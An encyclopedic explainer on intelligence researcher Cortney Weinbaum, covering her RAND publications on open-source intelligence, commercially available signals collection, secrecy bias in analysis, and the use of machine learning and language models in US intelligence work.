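# Cortney Weinbaum on AI, emerging technology and US intelligence

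## Who is Cortney Weinbaum, and what does she work on?

Cortney Weinbaum is an American researcher who studies how the United States gathers and analyses intelligence, and how new technology changes that work. She is a senior management scientist and senior national security researcher at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that advises governments, and was previously an intelligence officer. Most of her writing concerns the US intelligence community (IC), the government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence under the coordination of the Director of National Intelligence. She has written about what private citizens can now find out without a spy agency, artificial intelligence in analysis, the quality of the assessments that reach policymakers, and research ethics. She usually writes with co-authors, so many of the arguments attributed to her are also theirs.

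### Career

Weinbaum has a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Michigan. She started out in intelligence developing radio-frequency and electromagnetic collection systems, according to *Cortney Weinbaum*, a profile from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), where she sits on the Advisory Committee. The systems were for measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT), which uses physical traces such as the tremor of an underground explosion or chemical residue in soil. She did this work at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main producer of all-round military intelligence. A 2017 biography credited her with 14 years of work in the intelligence community and the Defense Department, which suggests she started no later than about 2003.

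She then led two teams that received the Meritorious Unit Citation, a group award from the Director of National Intelligence, for advancing the community's knowledge of two "intractable intelligence topics". Her Meridian International Center speaker biography, *Ms. Cortney Weinbaum*, places both awards before her move to RAND. The profiles don't name the topics, so an outsider can learn from the citations that the community valued the work, but very little about what it was.

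By 2016 she was publishing at RAND. RAND's profile of her co-author, *Sarah Harting*, lists a cybersecurity report from that year with Weinbaum among its twelve authors. An older profile from the American Institute of Physics, *Cortney Weinbaum*, gave her specialities as intelligence and cyber, and mentioned studies of the future of secrecy and of millennials in the intelligence workforce. She now specialises in intelligence and space. She also runs wargames and scenario exercises, and has led mixed teams through "structured analytic techniques", set procedures that make analysts test their assumptions and compare rival explanations.

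As part of her current job, Weinbaum leads RAND's international engagements and its "Track 2" dialogues with selected countries, which are unofficial meetings where experts from two countries discuss what their governments may find awkward to discuss formally. RAND and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, held one in New Delhi on 12 January 2024, sponsored by the US State Department. Its three panels covered Russian arms exports after the invasion of Ukraine, India's choice between importing weapons and building them, and the war's effect on Asian security. Weinbaum and the Indian scholar Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan edited the papers, by Bauer, Bommakanti and colleagues, which were published as *Conference Proceedings on Asia-Pacific and Indian Military and Defense Consequences* (2024). ORF's *Conference Proceedings on U.S.-Indian Security and Defense Industrial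 Cooperation* (2025) describes a meeting that September as the third in the series.

In March 2026 she spoke in Washington on a panel about space partnerships. According to Meridian International Center's *National Security Space Partnerships within the America First Framework* (2026), she argued that looser export rules do not change behaviour straight away, because organisations remain unsure what the rules allow. This fits her work on intelligence agencies, where habit is often a bigger obstacle than law or machinery.

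### RAND, its sponsors and its kinds of publication

RAND does much of its defence intelligence research in its National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development centre (a private body that the government pays over the long term for research it does not do in-house). *SIGINT for Anyone* (2017), by Weinbaum, Berner and McClintock, lists the institute's sponsors as the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defence agencies and the part of the intelligence community within the Defense Department. The client list on RAND's *National Security Research Division* page also includes the Departments of State and Commerce, and the governments of Japan and South Korea.

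So the agencies help to pay for Weinbaum's criticism of their habits. Sponsorship brings researchers close to officials and to problems that an academic might never hear about, but it also gives them some reason to prefer advice that an agency head could adopt. There are safeguards. The Defense Department funded *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (2018), by Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, but they state that the government did not direct the work and that the views in it are not the government's. The paper is not especially cautious, and at one point raises the question of whether analysts will need to belong to separate agencies at all.

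How far readers can rely on a claim depends a good deal on the kind of publication it comes from. RAND research reports, such as *Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence* (2022) by Weinbaum, Knopp and colleagues, present findings and the method behind them and go through formal review. According to a notice in Treverton's 2008 report, *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis*, all RAND reports undergo "rigorous peer review."

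A "Perspective", which RAND now files under "expert insights", is usually shorter and looser. For *SIGINT for Anyone*, the three authors searched public, unclassified material for products that would contradict the belief that only governments can intercept signals. They call this market scan exploratory. Such a search can show that a product exists, but not how well it works or how many people use it. The 2018 Perspective began with a workshop of RAND colleagues who had held senior intelligence, defence and congressional posts, and its authors say they "did not conduct new research". Its reviewers were Stephen Cambone, a former Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, and Andrew Liepman, a RAND analyst who had been second in command at the National Counterterrorism Center. Both are well informed, though they come from the same professional community as the authors.

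Journal articles have to be accepted by editors outside the author's institution. Academic journals typically send manuscripts to anonymous specialists, while professional journals may rely more on an editorial board. *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, has such a board. Its chair, Pulju, wrote *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, which carries a notice that its statements are the author's alone. Weinbaum's article with the Air Force general John Shanahan appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a military professional journal.

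Op-eds get the lightest checks. An editor decides whether the piece is worth running, and the argument rests on the writer's experience. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, invites submissions from practitioners and adds a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's, as it does at the end of *America's Intelligence Satellites Are Proliferating*. Weinbaum also writes for the press and has an author page at Government Executive, a news outlet for federal officials. Her opinion pieces are a good guide to what she thinks, but weaker evidence than the reports.

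### How an intelligence question gets its answer

Her proposals mostly concern particular steps in the process practitioners call TCPED (tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination). Suppose, for example, that a US official wants to know whether a foreign navy has started using a port that its owners describe as purely commercial.

**Tasking** turns the official's question into instructions for the people who run satellites, antennas and human sources. A national list of priorities is supposed to guide this, but Weinbaum and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the list has only a marginal effect on routine tasking, because each type of collection has its own manager in its own agency. The CIA manages human and open sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) manages intercepts, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) manages imagery, and DIA manages MASINT. The official's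 question about the port is therefore split into several questions for different agencies.

**Collection** comes next. NGA obtains satellite pictures of the harbour, with radar images for night and cloud. NSA collects signals intelligence (SIGINT), which is drawn from intercepted communications, radar and other electronic emissions. Specialists divide a signal into externals and internals. The externals are features such as strength, frequency and modulation, which might reveal a naval radar on a ship in the port even if the crew sends no messages. The internals are the content of the message, perhaps a harbour pilot discussing a berth, and they may need decryption or translation.

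Shipping data provide another view. International rules require passenger ships, and all ships over 300 tons on international voyages, to broadcast their position through the automatic identification system, which is meant to prevent collisions. Companies pick up these broadcasts by satellite and sell them. The records are publicly available information, meaning that anyone can lawfully obtain them, free or by purchase, and that no intelligence officer has yet assessed them. They are much more useful alongside a satellite image. If the image shows a ship at the quay but the data don't, the ship has switched off its transmitter or is broadcasting a false position. Weinbaum and her colleagues use the trade's term "dark" for a ship that does either.

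**Processing** makes this material usable. Software or people decrypt and translate the intercepts, and fit the images to map coordinates. **Exploitation** works out what they mean, as when an imagery specialist recognises the hull as a frigate. A lot of intelligence gets stuck here. In 2018 Weinbaum and colleagues reported that NSA processes, translates or disseminates only a fraction of the signals it collects, and that NGA takes in far more imagery than its analysts can look at. An analyst at another agency might speak the harbour pilot's language and have time to help, but would have very limited access to the raw recording.

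The acronym has no letter for analysis, although analysis is the step that answers the official's question. Suppose someone matches the gaps in the shipping data with commercial satellite photographs and concludes that an undeclared vessel used the same berth four times. That conclusion is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence produced from publicly available information to answer a specific intelligence question. The purchased data alone were not OSINT, because nobody had yet checked them or used them to answer a question.

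An all-source analyst, at the CIA or DIA for instance, then combines every available kind of intelligence, secret and public, into one assessment. Here that means the OSINT, the intercepts and the classified images. Combining them matters because each source alone could have an innocent explanation. A frigate at the quay might have come in for emergency repairs. Four visits, a radar signal each time and a conversation about a permanent fuel store are harder to explain away, though the fuel could still be for someone else.

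The analyst handles that remaining doubt through tradecraft, the tools and methods that intelligence officers use to collect and analyse information. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards that analytic products must meet. They must be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must also describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption, and consider alternatives. To meet the directive, a paper on the port would have to state how likely naval use is, which part of the judgment rests on a single intercept, and why the repair theory looks weaker. A paper that simply announced a secret naval base would not meet the directive, even if the base turned out to be real.

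**Dissemination** is the delivery of the assessment, and it is hard to time. The 2018 Perspective quotes the CIA analyst Jack Davis on the dilemma that an analyst who waits for hard evidence usually warns too late, while one who predicts without it may not be believed. If the paper on the port arrives after the navy has signed a lease, the official has lost the chance to talk the host government out of it. Secrecy also complicates dissemination, because the official can show that government a commercial photograph immediately, but showing it the intercept would require a decision to declassify, and NSA might lose the source.

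The chain can also produce the same answer twice, or two different answers. Weinbaum and colleagues describe analysts working on questions that another agency settled days, weeks or even months before, because agencies generally don't catalogue their replies to one-off requests. They propose managing the whole chain centrally and leaving the execution to the agencies, perhaps with an office under the Director of National Intelligence that has "super user" access to every source and method. A House of Representatives committee had complained about the same divisions in 1996, and Weinbaum and colleagues themselves use the word "fantasy" for a fully unified system. A disloyal employee could also do the most harm in an office with access to everything. Another chapter of the same Perspective deals with the aftermath of Edward Snowden's theft of NSA files and other insider cases.

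### Main publications

- 2016: *A Framework for Exploring Cybersecurity Policy Options*, with Igor Mikolic-Torreira as first author and ten others.
- 2017: *SIGINT for Anyone*, with Steven Berner and Bruce McClintock.
- 2017: *Roadmap to Succeed in the Open*, a guide for NGA, with Richard Girven and Arthur Chan.
- 2018: "Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age", *Joint Force Quarterly*, with John Shanahan.
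- September 2018: *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, with John Parachini, Richard Girven, Michael Decker and Richard Baffa.
- 2019: *Ethics in Scientific Research*, with Eric Landree, Marjory Blumenthal, Tepring Piquado and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez.
- February 2022: *Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence*, with Bradley Knopp, Soo Kim and Yuliya Shokh.
- September 2024: *Conference Proceedings on Asia-Pacific and Indian Military and Defense Consequences*, as editor, with Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan.

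## What can outsiders now collect, and why do agencies neglect public information?

Intercepting signals once required a government's money and legal powers. In the experience of Weinbaum and colleagues, many US officials in 2017 believed it still did, and that belief prompted the market scan in *SIGINT for Anyone*.

Weinbaum and her co-authors planned to study only the commercial market, but soon found tools that were easy to get despite being illegal in the United States. They therefore sorted capabilities by who could get them. A capability is government-only if governments build and run it, or if a company runs it but serves only governments. It is commercialised if anyone can buy it legally, and democratised if anyone can get it, including on the black market or by building it at home. Every private capability they found in space was commercialised, but some on the ground and online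 were illicit or home-made.

### Ships, radio maps and spyware

Ship tracking was the most mature private use of signals. Large ships must broadcast their positions, using a system that dates from the early 1990s. At first only coastal stations could receive the broadcasts. Governments and companies began experimenting with satellite receivers in 2005, and from 2008 firms such as exactEarth, ORBCOMM and Spire launched satellite constellations that extended coverage to the open ocean. Windward, an Israeli company, combines the broadcasts with imagery and older records, and its software learns normal patterns of behaviour and flags departures from them.

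Suppose a tanker stops broadcasting its position in mid-ocean. A tracking company's software can check months of the ship's past positions and find that it has never gone silent on this route before. Twelve hours later, at 15 knots, the tanker could be anywhere within 180 nautical miles of its last position, a circle of about 100,000 square nautical miles, which is a large area to photograph in detail. But the ship's past routes make some parts of the circle much more likely than others, and the company can order a satellite radar image of those parts. If a ship of the right length appears in the image and no broadcast is coming from it, it is probably the tanker. None of this needs a secret source, and a foreign coast guard could have the result the same day. The image won't show why the broadcasts stopped, and the cause might just be a faulty transmitter.

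Radio could narrow the search further. HawkEye 360, an American company founded in 2015, was planning to fly three small satellites in formation and locate many kinds of transmitter from space. Satellites can do this by comparing when each one receives the same signal. A tanker that has turned off its position broadcast probably still has its navigation radar on. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if satellite A picks up a radar pulse a tenth of a millisecond before satellite B, the ship is 30 kilometres closer to A. That places it on a particular curve on the sea. Comparing A's timing with satellite C's gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross.

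Other tools were cheaper and more harmful. In 2009 insurgents in Iraq used SkyGrabber, a $26 Russian program, to capture unencrypted video that American Predator drones were sending through commercial satellites. In 2015 a security researcher showed that a $1,000 home-made device could feed false data to GlobalStar, a satellite network used to track hikers and monitor pipelines. The Italian firm Hacking Team charged $200,000 a year for software that eavesdrops on a target's phone or computer, and its reported clients included American and Russian agencies. Jealous partners and worried parents could subscribe to simpler spyware for $50 to $200. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, built a small bulk surveillance system in one week for less than $900. It could search the traffic it collected, identify anonymous users and plant malware on their machines.

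One good counterexample refutes the claim that only governments can do this, and Weinbaum and colleagues have several. But a market scan can't show how common or how good such tools are. For products still in development, the team had only the makers' descriptions, and HawkEye 360's satellites had not yet flown. Some of their examples aren't really intelligence. They include a man who jammed HBO in 1986 to broadcast his own message, and they accept that, of the ways to interfere with satellites, only eavesdropping is clearly SIGINT. Even ship tracking is a rather weak example, since the law requires the ships to broadcast their presence.

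### What governments should do about it

Weinbaum and colleagues found no private system that could replace a government one. They expected private systems to serve mainly as cues for government ones. For example, an agency can use an unclassified ship track to decide where to point a classified satellite, and foreign partners can see the track too. But any adversary can now buy what only a rival state used to have, so agencies need ways to protect their own operations and officers.

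The paper's policy discussion consists mostly of questions, such as how the rules against monitoring Americans apply when the government uses a sensor it doesn't control, and whether the Department of Commerce should refuse launch permits to some satellites. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), a research centre for US space programmes, explained why such regulation is difficult. Anyone with a receiver on the right frequency can collect signals without sending any, which gives the police little to detect. An adversary might also learn exactly where to look from a ban on collecting over one area or in one frequency band.

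The paper uses satellite imagery as its model for technology and spending. Commercial satellites took over work that did not need the best government ones, which freed the expensive systems for harder tasks and saved money. The paper suggests that signals intelligence could change in the same way on a smaller scale, but it gives no estimate of the savings. On staffing, it says only that the government needs a workforce able to use the new tools appropriately.

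### Why analysts leave public information alone

If outsiders can learn this much from public information, agencies presumably could too. *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, a 2018 paper by Weinbaum, Parachini and three other RAND researchers, argues that all-source analysts mostly don't use it. The paper followed a 2017 workshop on the intelligence community's blind spots and the changes it was least prepared for. The chapter on publicly available information is based on published examples and the researchers' familiarity with the agencies. They did not survey analysts or count how often assessments cite public sources.

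Many of their examples come from North Korea, where internet access and social media are extremely limited. They reason that if public sources work there, such sources should work better almost anywhere else. On 3 September 2017 the Norwegian research foundation NORSAR recorded an underground explosion in North Korea from 7,360 kilometres away, 11 minutes after it happened. NORSAR estimated its yield at 250 kilotons, which made it by far the largest of the country's nuclear tests. Other analysts concluded that the regime's claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb was plausible.

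A month later two outside experts, Martyn Williams and Doug Madory, noticed that North Korea had gained an internet connection through the Russian company TransTeleCom. Until then the country's only link had run through China. Weinbaum and colleagues point out that an agency would have treated this discovery as signals intelligence and probably classified it highly, so US policymakers could not have used it in public.

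They also describe the work of Bellingcat, whose founder, Eliot Higgins, started as a blogger identifying weapons in Syrian social media posts, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). In 2017 Bellingcat matched a Ukrainian Twitter user's photographs with satellite images to show that Russia was breaking an agreement to withdraw heavy weapons. The full-scale war in Ukraine has since produced many more such sources. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023) describes how sensors and recording devices made everyone a potential source and made some fabricated Russian propaganda hard to sustain.

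The most convincing reason Weinbaum and colleagues give for why analysts neglect public information is the risk of blame. An analyst who trusts a public source that turns out to be fake faces punishment or embarrassment, while one who ignores public sources almost never does. Using public sources is also inconvenient, because analysts keep their files, messages and software mostly on classified computers and have to switch to the internet. Moving material between the two risks spilling secrets onto an open system, which carries severe penalties. The analyst may produce a somewhat better assessment but personally gains little from it.

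Weinbaum and her colleagues also blame distrust of anything the agency didn't collect itself, the volume of data in awkward formats, and the way agencies divide up work. Agencies tend to hand everything unclassified to an OSINT office, so a signals specialist can regard public radio data as somebody else's job. Weinbaum and her colleagues want specialists in every discipline to look for public sources in their own field, and analysts to practise this in teams so that nobody has to be the only one citing a tweet. They acknowledge that the CIA and DIA already had groups collecting social media and rating its credibility, and that analysts had more trouble with data from public sensors.

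In a 2015 RAND op-ed, *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy*, Weinbaum, Rich Girven and Sina Beaghley had already argued for classifying less. They complained that agencies often give a finished assessment the highest classification of any source behind it, even when no reader could identify the source and the conclusion matches what is already public. They wanted agencies to classify only the most sensitive material and concentrate on protecting it, rehearse their response to leaks, and set up teams with the authority to release information quickly. They also suggested publishing some open-source analysis without revealing that the government wrote it. That might be inexpensive and practical, but it fits poorly with the op-ed's call for more transparency.

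### Russia, China and January 6

Weinbaum made the complaint far more sharply in her own Defense One op-ed, RAND's *The Intelligence Community's Deadly Bias Toward Classified Sources* (2021). She accused the agencies of "willful blindness" and gave three main examples: Russia's online campaigns to influence foreign elections, America's poor understanding of China's aims, and the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

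An agency can fail to collect public information, collect it but misread it, or give a sound warning that nobody acts on. Weinbaum mainly criticizes analysts for not looking at public information, so each example supports her criticism only if that was the failure.

Weinbaum's strongest example is Russia's campaign on Americans' social media accounts, which ran for at least six months. European governments, researchers and journalists had already documented similar operations in Estonia, Georgia, Ukraine and Britain. The 2018 Perspective quotes a New Yorker article that called the lack of open-source analysis an "intelligence failure", and Weinbaum adds that elected officials said they had not had adequate warning. But reading the posts would not have been enough, because someone also had to recognise a foreign campaign among many ordinary arguments. The officials' complaints also call for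 some caution. Weinbaum and colleagues noted in 2018 that after Russia's invasion of Crimea and the rise of Islamic State, intelligence officials said they had given warning, while some policymakers said that it came too late or that nothing feasible could be done.

The China example is mostly about sharing information. Senior advisers had recommended that Congress create a centre to translate important Chinese documents for English-speaking readers. Weinbaum replied that the government already had an open-source centre, which had closed its website. The closure explains why outsiders could not read the centre's translations, but it does not show that the agencies had failed to collect the documents.

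January 6 is harder to judge from the op-ed. Weinbaum says the people who overran the Capitol had organised and announced their intentions publicly, so the information was available, but officials may not have seen it, may have taken it for bluster, or may have passed on a warning that went unheeded. The CIA and NSA exist to watch foreigners and face strict limits on monitoring Americans, so the law, as well as any preference for secrets, helps explain their absence from American social media.

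Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a useful comparison because this time the agencies got it right. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they predicted a large assault in the autumn of 2021, but only after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Vladimir Putin had already signaled his intentions in public, including in a long essay. Weinbaum could fairly say that the clues were in the open first. A defender of secret collection could answer that leaders publish many threats, and that the secret plans showed this one was serious.

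### Does the word "secret" make people trust information more?

Psychologists have tested something close to the bias Weinbaum describes. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) ran three experiments for *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In one, participants read two real US policy papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, which took opposite sides on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified and which as always public. Most participants thought the supposedly classified paper was more accurate and better reasoned, according to the researchers' account quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*.

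*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. The difference was statistically significant but only about 5 per cent of the scale. In another experiment, people gave secret information more weight when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

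Later experiments included intelligence professionals, and their results are mixed. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, summarise two of them. Pedersen and Jansen gave invented scenarios to intelligence students and professionals, who put more weight on secret information than on open sources. The effect disappeared when the problems were simpler. Mandel and colleagues tested professional analysts using only meta-information (details about a report, not its contents) and did not find the effect.

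Commenting on Richey's post, Dick Heuer questioned whether trusting secret information more is a bias, since a bias has to lead people wrong and nobody had shown that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper story. Kristan Wheaton answered that the experimenters had changed only the label, so the content could not explain any difference in trust. Both have a point. A "secret" label may be a reasonable clue to quality in ordinary life, as another commenter suggested, but it becomes less reliable the more freely officials use it, which is another argument for the 2015 proposal to classify less. However, a gap of half a point on an 11-point scale is too small to explain why analysts would ignore whole categories of evidence. Fear of blame and inconvenient computers probably matter more.

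### Advantage and privacy

Some intelligence professionals value secrecy more than Weinbaum does. Jennifer Sims, an intelligence scholar quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, judges open-source work by the competitive edge it provides, and warns that "edges disappear if you give them away". Even when every source is public, a published assessment can show an adversary which of its habits exposed it. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communication, lists adversary adaptation among the risks of releasing intelligence.

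The best reply to Sims is that an agency can use public information without publishing its conclusions. An analyst can combine ship tracks with an intercept and keep the result secret. Sims's argument therefore supports care about disclosure but gives little reason to ignore the tracks. The drawback of secrecy is that foreign partners and officials without clearances can't use the result.

Privacy is a harder problem. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company. If an agency can buy similar records from a data broker, it can learn much the same things about a person without a warrant, and that person probably never knew the records were for sale.

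Defenders of buying such data can answer that foreign intelligence services and private firms can buy it too, so a ban on American agencies alone would not make anyone's movements secret. They could accept purchases but strictly limit searching for Americans or keeping their records. This argument works well for shipping data, which usually tracks vessels. It is less persuasive for phone locations, because a government can use what it buys to arrest or deport people. If anything, foreign spies' ability to buy the same records is a reason to restrict sales to everyone.

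### Policy in 2025 and 2026

Official policy has moved much closer to Weinbaum's position. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Push to Elevate Open Source Intelligence* describes a House defence bill for fiscal year 2022 directing the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to plan for giving OSINT equal standing with classified collection. According to CSIS's *Responding to OSINT*, the intelligence community now defines OSINT as intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information, so bought data has the same standing as free data. It also calls OSINT "the INT of first resort", where "INT" is shorthand for a type of intelligence.

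Taken literally, "first resort" means that an analyst should check what is public before asking for a satellite or a spy, which is close to Weinbaum's later proposal to make public information the first layer of intelligence. This applies to a broad range of work, and Small Wars Journal finds open methods especially cost-effective for documenting conflicts, attributing attacks, tracking sanctions evasion and working out a target's routine. But the definition doesn't change the incentives that Weinbaum and colleagues described in 2018, and an analyst at a classified terminal may still decide that using the internet isn't worth the trouble.

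Officials also disagree about who should do the work. The CIA (2024) published William Usher's case for a separate open-source agency in a September 2024 issue of its journal, alongside a view from its own Directorate of Digital Innovation. A new agency might help with Weinbaum's 2021 complaint that successive administrations had let the existing Open Source Enterprise shrink. But it could worsen another problem she raised, by giving analysts outside the new agency a better excuse to treat public information as somebody else's job.

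## How should AI change intelligence analysis, and what could go wrong?

Public information and secretly collected material are both hard to use, partly because there is so much of each. In *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018) argue that agencies need machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to cope with the volume, but that it won't help much unless they also change how they store data, hire people and buy technology.

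When the article came out, Shanahan was running Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. The article presents Maven as a model but gives no results from it. Its evidence is mostly the authors' own experience, press reports and official plans. It is best read as an informed argument for a policy that one of its authors was running.

### Too much data, too little of it usable

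Weinbaum and Shanahan say that analysts have more data than they can search, yet too little that they can reach and use to check a conclusion. Agencies keep data in many formats, on disconnected systems and without an agreed vocabulary. One database might list a ship by name, another by hull number and a third only by time and coordinates. A person can work out that the entries describe the same ship, but only after finding and opening all three.

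Buying more sensors makes this worse. The Pentagon was planning thousands of unmanned aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles but had no clear plan for analysing what they would record.

Later testimony supports the diagnosis. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who helped found Maven, said in 2026 that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cukor has an interest in defending Maven, and his percentages sound like a figure of speech, but his complaint matches the one from 2018.

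### Speeding up the loop

The article borrows a model from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who described fighting as a repeated loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means gathering data, and orienting means working out what the data mean in context. The side that completes the loop faster leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Weinbaum and Shanahan doubt that anyone can still achieve "information dominance" and think being faster may be the best advantage available.

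Machine learning mainly shortens observing and orienting. Suppose drones film 100,000 vehicles in a day, and 100 of them are missile launchers. A vision model that catches 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else will produce 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. An analyst then has about 1,100 clips to review instead of 100,000. But more than nine in ten alerts are wrong, so someone still has to work out which are correct.

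Combining sources reduces false alarms. If radio intercepts can pick out launchers with the same accuracy, and the analyst keeps only the vehicles that both methods flag, about 90 launchers and 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the two methods make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same out-of-date record, they will make the same mistakes, and their agreement won't help confirm that a vehicle is a launcher.

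Weinbaum and Shanahan also expect AI to speed up decisions and actions. They describe systems that weigh options and start an action in milliseconds, or respond to a warning before an operator has time to read it, within limits that people have approved in advance. The article moves rather quickly from helping analysts search video to this very different use.

### The five changes

Weinbaum and Shanahan want agencies to start by assuming that **every analyst needs all potentially relevant data** from every source. Data that look useless today may matter years later, so agencies should keep them in searchable archives, subject to the rules on information about Americans. Analysts would then spend less time searching for things they already know to look for and more time finding patterns nobody asked about.

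Agencies would also **build computer systems around operational problems**. These systems would use common data standards and open designs that other software can connect to, rather than closed designs that only the vendor can change. Agencies would often send the algorithm to where the data is stored, because moving a huge video archive is slow.

**Public information would become the first layer** of what an agency knows, with secret collection filling the gaps.

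**Analysts would move from processing one kind of data to combining several.** The authors compare the current arrangement to a production line, where each person handles one kind of collection. They want more analysts who work across kinds, with more training in synthesis and creativity. They don't say how many deep specialists an agency would still need. This is a significant gap, because someone who combines radar with imagery has to know when a radar specialist would distrust the reading.

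Finally, they want agencies to change how they **hire, budget and buy**. If a security clearance takes two years, a technologist's knowledge is two years old by the time they start work. Contracting officers default to the cheapest bid that meets the minimum standard, and reforms that start in small "innovation offices" stall when agencies try to extend them. These changes are perhaps the most important in the article, since the others depend on them. CSIS reports that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still finding duplicated work and restrictive data rules in the Pentagon's effort to connect its sensors and commanders.

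A translation journal on the website of Taiwan's defence ministry carried a Chinese version of Weinbaum and Shanahan's article in December 2018. In *Intelligence in a Data-driven Age by Cortney Weinbaum and John N.T. Shanahan*, Prabhu (2019), an Indian army officer, called the article a "must read" for his country's intelligence community. His review is almost entirely favourable, and he is sometimes too easily impressed by data. For example, he praises a public database for locating Osama bin Laden to within a radius of 200 kilometres, but a circle that size covers about 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Greece.

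The article's warning about China also struck Prabhu. It came from a 2017 forecast by Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industries by 2030. The 2025 prediction was wrong for the most capable models. American companies still make the strongest publicly available systems, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. But a lead of months is short compared with a two-year clearance process, so the article's argument for urgency still holds.

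### Algorithms and "need to know"

Agencies share each secret only with people who need it for their work, even if others have the same clearance. Weinbaum and Shanahan admit that their plan threatens this principle. An algorithm might read data that the analyst using it isn't allowed to see, and agencies would have to decide how far to trust its output and how to audit it.

The earlier example of a foreign port shows why this is difficult. Suppose the CIA has a source in the harbour master's office, and an algorithm with access to the source's reports sends a DIA analyst a tip to watch berth four on Tuesday. If the tip includes the reason, it exposes the source to someone with no need to know. Without the reason, the analyst can't describe the quality of the source, as ICD 203 requires, or tell a good tip from a software error. Even unexplained tips can expose the source, because an analyst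 who receives several accurate ones may guess where they come from.

As a compromise, the software could reveal only that relevant material exists and pass the question to a colleague who has access. That would protect the source fairly well, but waiting for the colleague would slow a process the authors want to speed up. Agencies should probably accept the delay for human sources, who can be killed if exposed, and share sensor data much more freely. The article doesn't make this distinction, and "all potentially relevant data" is too broad without it.

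### What else could go wrong

Weinbaum and Shanahan worry about AI outputs that nobody can explain. They cite press reports of AI systems inventing languages that their programmers could not read, but this is weak evidence because the story concerned Facebook chatbots that had drifted into repetitive English while practising negotiation. A better example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and won with tactics no human had taught it. Players can soon tell from the game whether a strange move was good, but an intelligence officer may have to act on a strange warning before finding out whether it was right.

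An adversary can also tamper with the data. The authors expected this and wanted agencies to train analysts to recognise altered material. Generative AI has since made such material harder to recognise. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, imagines a country that hides its important phone calls among ten times as many fakes. An eavesdropper who can't tell them apart would pick a real one only one time in eleven. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, concludes that human agents will become more valuable, because an agent may know which calls took place.

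Weinbaum and Shanahan call over-reliance on technology the "Achilles' heel" of their proposal. Forces that depend on large amounts of data may do badly against a low-tech enemy in the mountains of Afghanistan, who produces little of it. A more advanced enemy might blind American systems or feed them false data. They therefore want to keep officers skilled in older methods, though they don't say how an agency would maintain those skills.

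They end by asking, without answering, whether countries will slow their machines to the speed of human thought or automate fully for fear that a rival will do so first. The pressure to automate is real, but so far it has appeared mostly in arguments over rules. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its Claude models and drop contract terms restricting fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, according to CSIS, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

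### Language models and analysts' skills

In 2018 the authors were thinking mainly about software that sorts images and finds patterns. Language models can also do some of the reading and writing that make up much of an analyst's day. The Cipher Brief describes a CIA system called OSIRIS, which summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. NSA software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant intercepts. Some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

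Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" within a few years, helping to draft reports and test conclusions. Analysts are still working out how to check and cite what it produces. Other steps also limit how much time AI saves. For example, AI may find a connection in seconds, but the analyst may then wait days for other agencies to coordinate on the text.

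There is less evidence that analysts are losing skills than the common warnings suggest. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advised the Air Force to plan against the "potential atrophy" of analysts' skills. That precaution is sensible, but it doesn't show that analysts have lost skills. The RAND team, which did not include Weinbaum, also recommended choosing new tools sparingly, because staff tire of them, and teaching analysts the limits of a system's training data so they can anticipate its errors.

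The worry is still plausible, because someone who edits a machine's draft gets less practice at deciding which evidence matters, and a new analyst may never learn how. An agency could test for this by having analysts write some assessments without the tools every year and comparing their quality over time.

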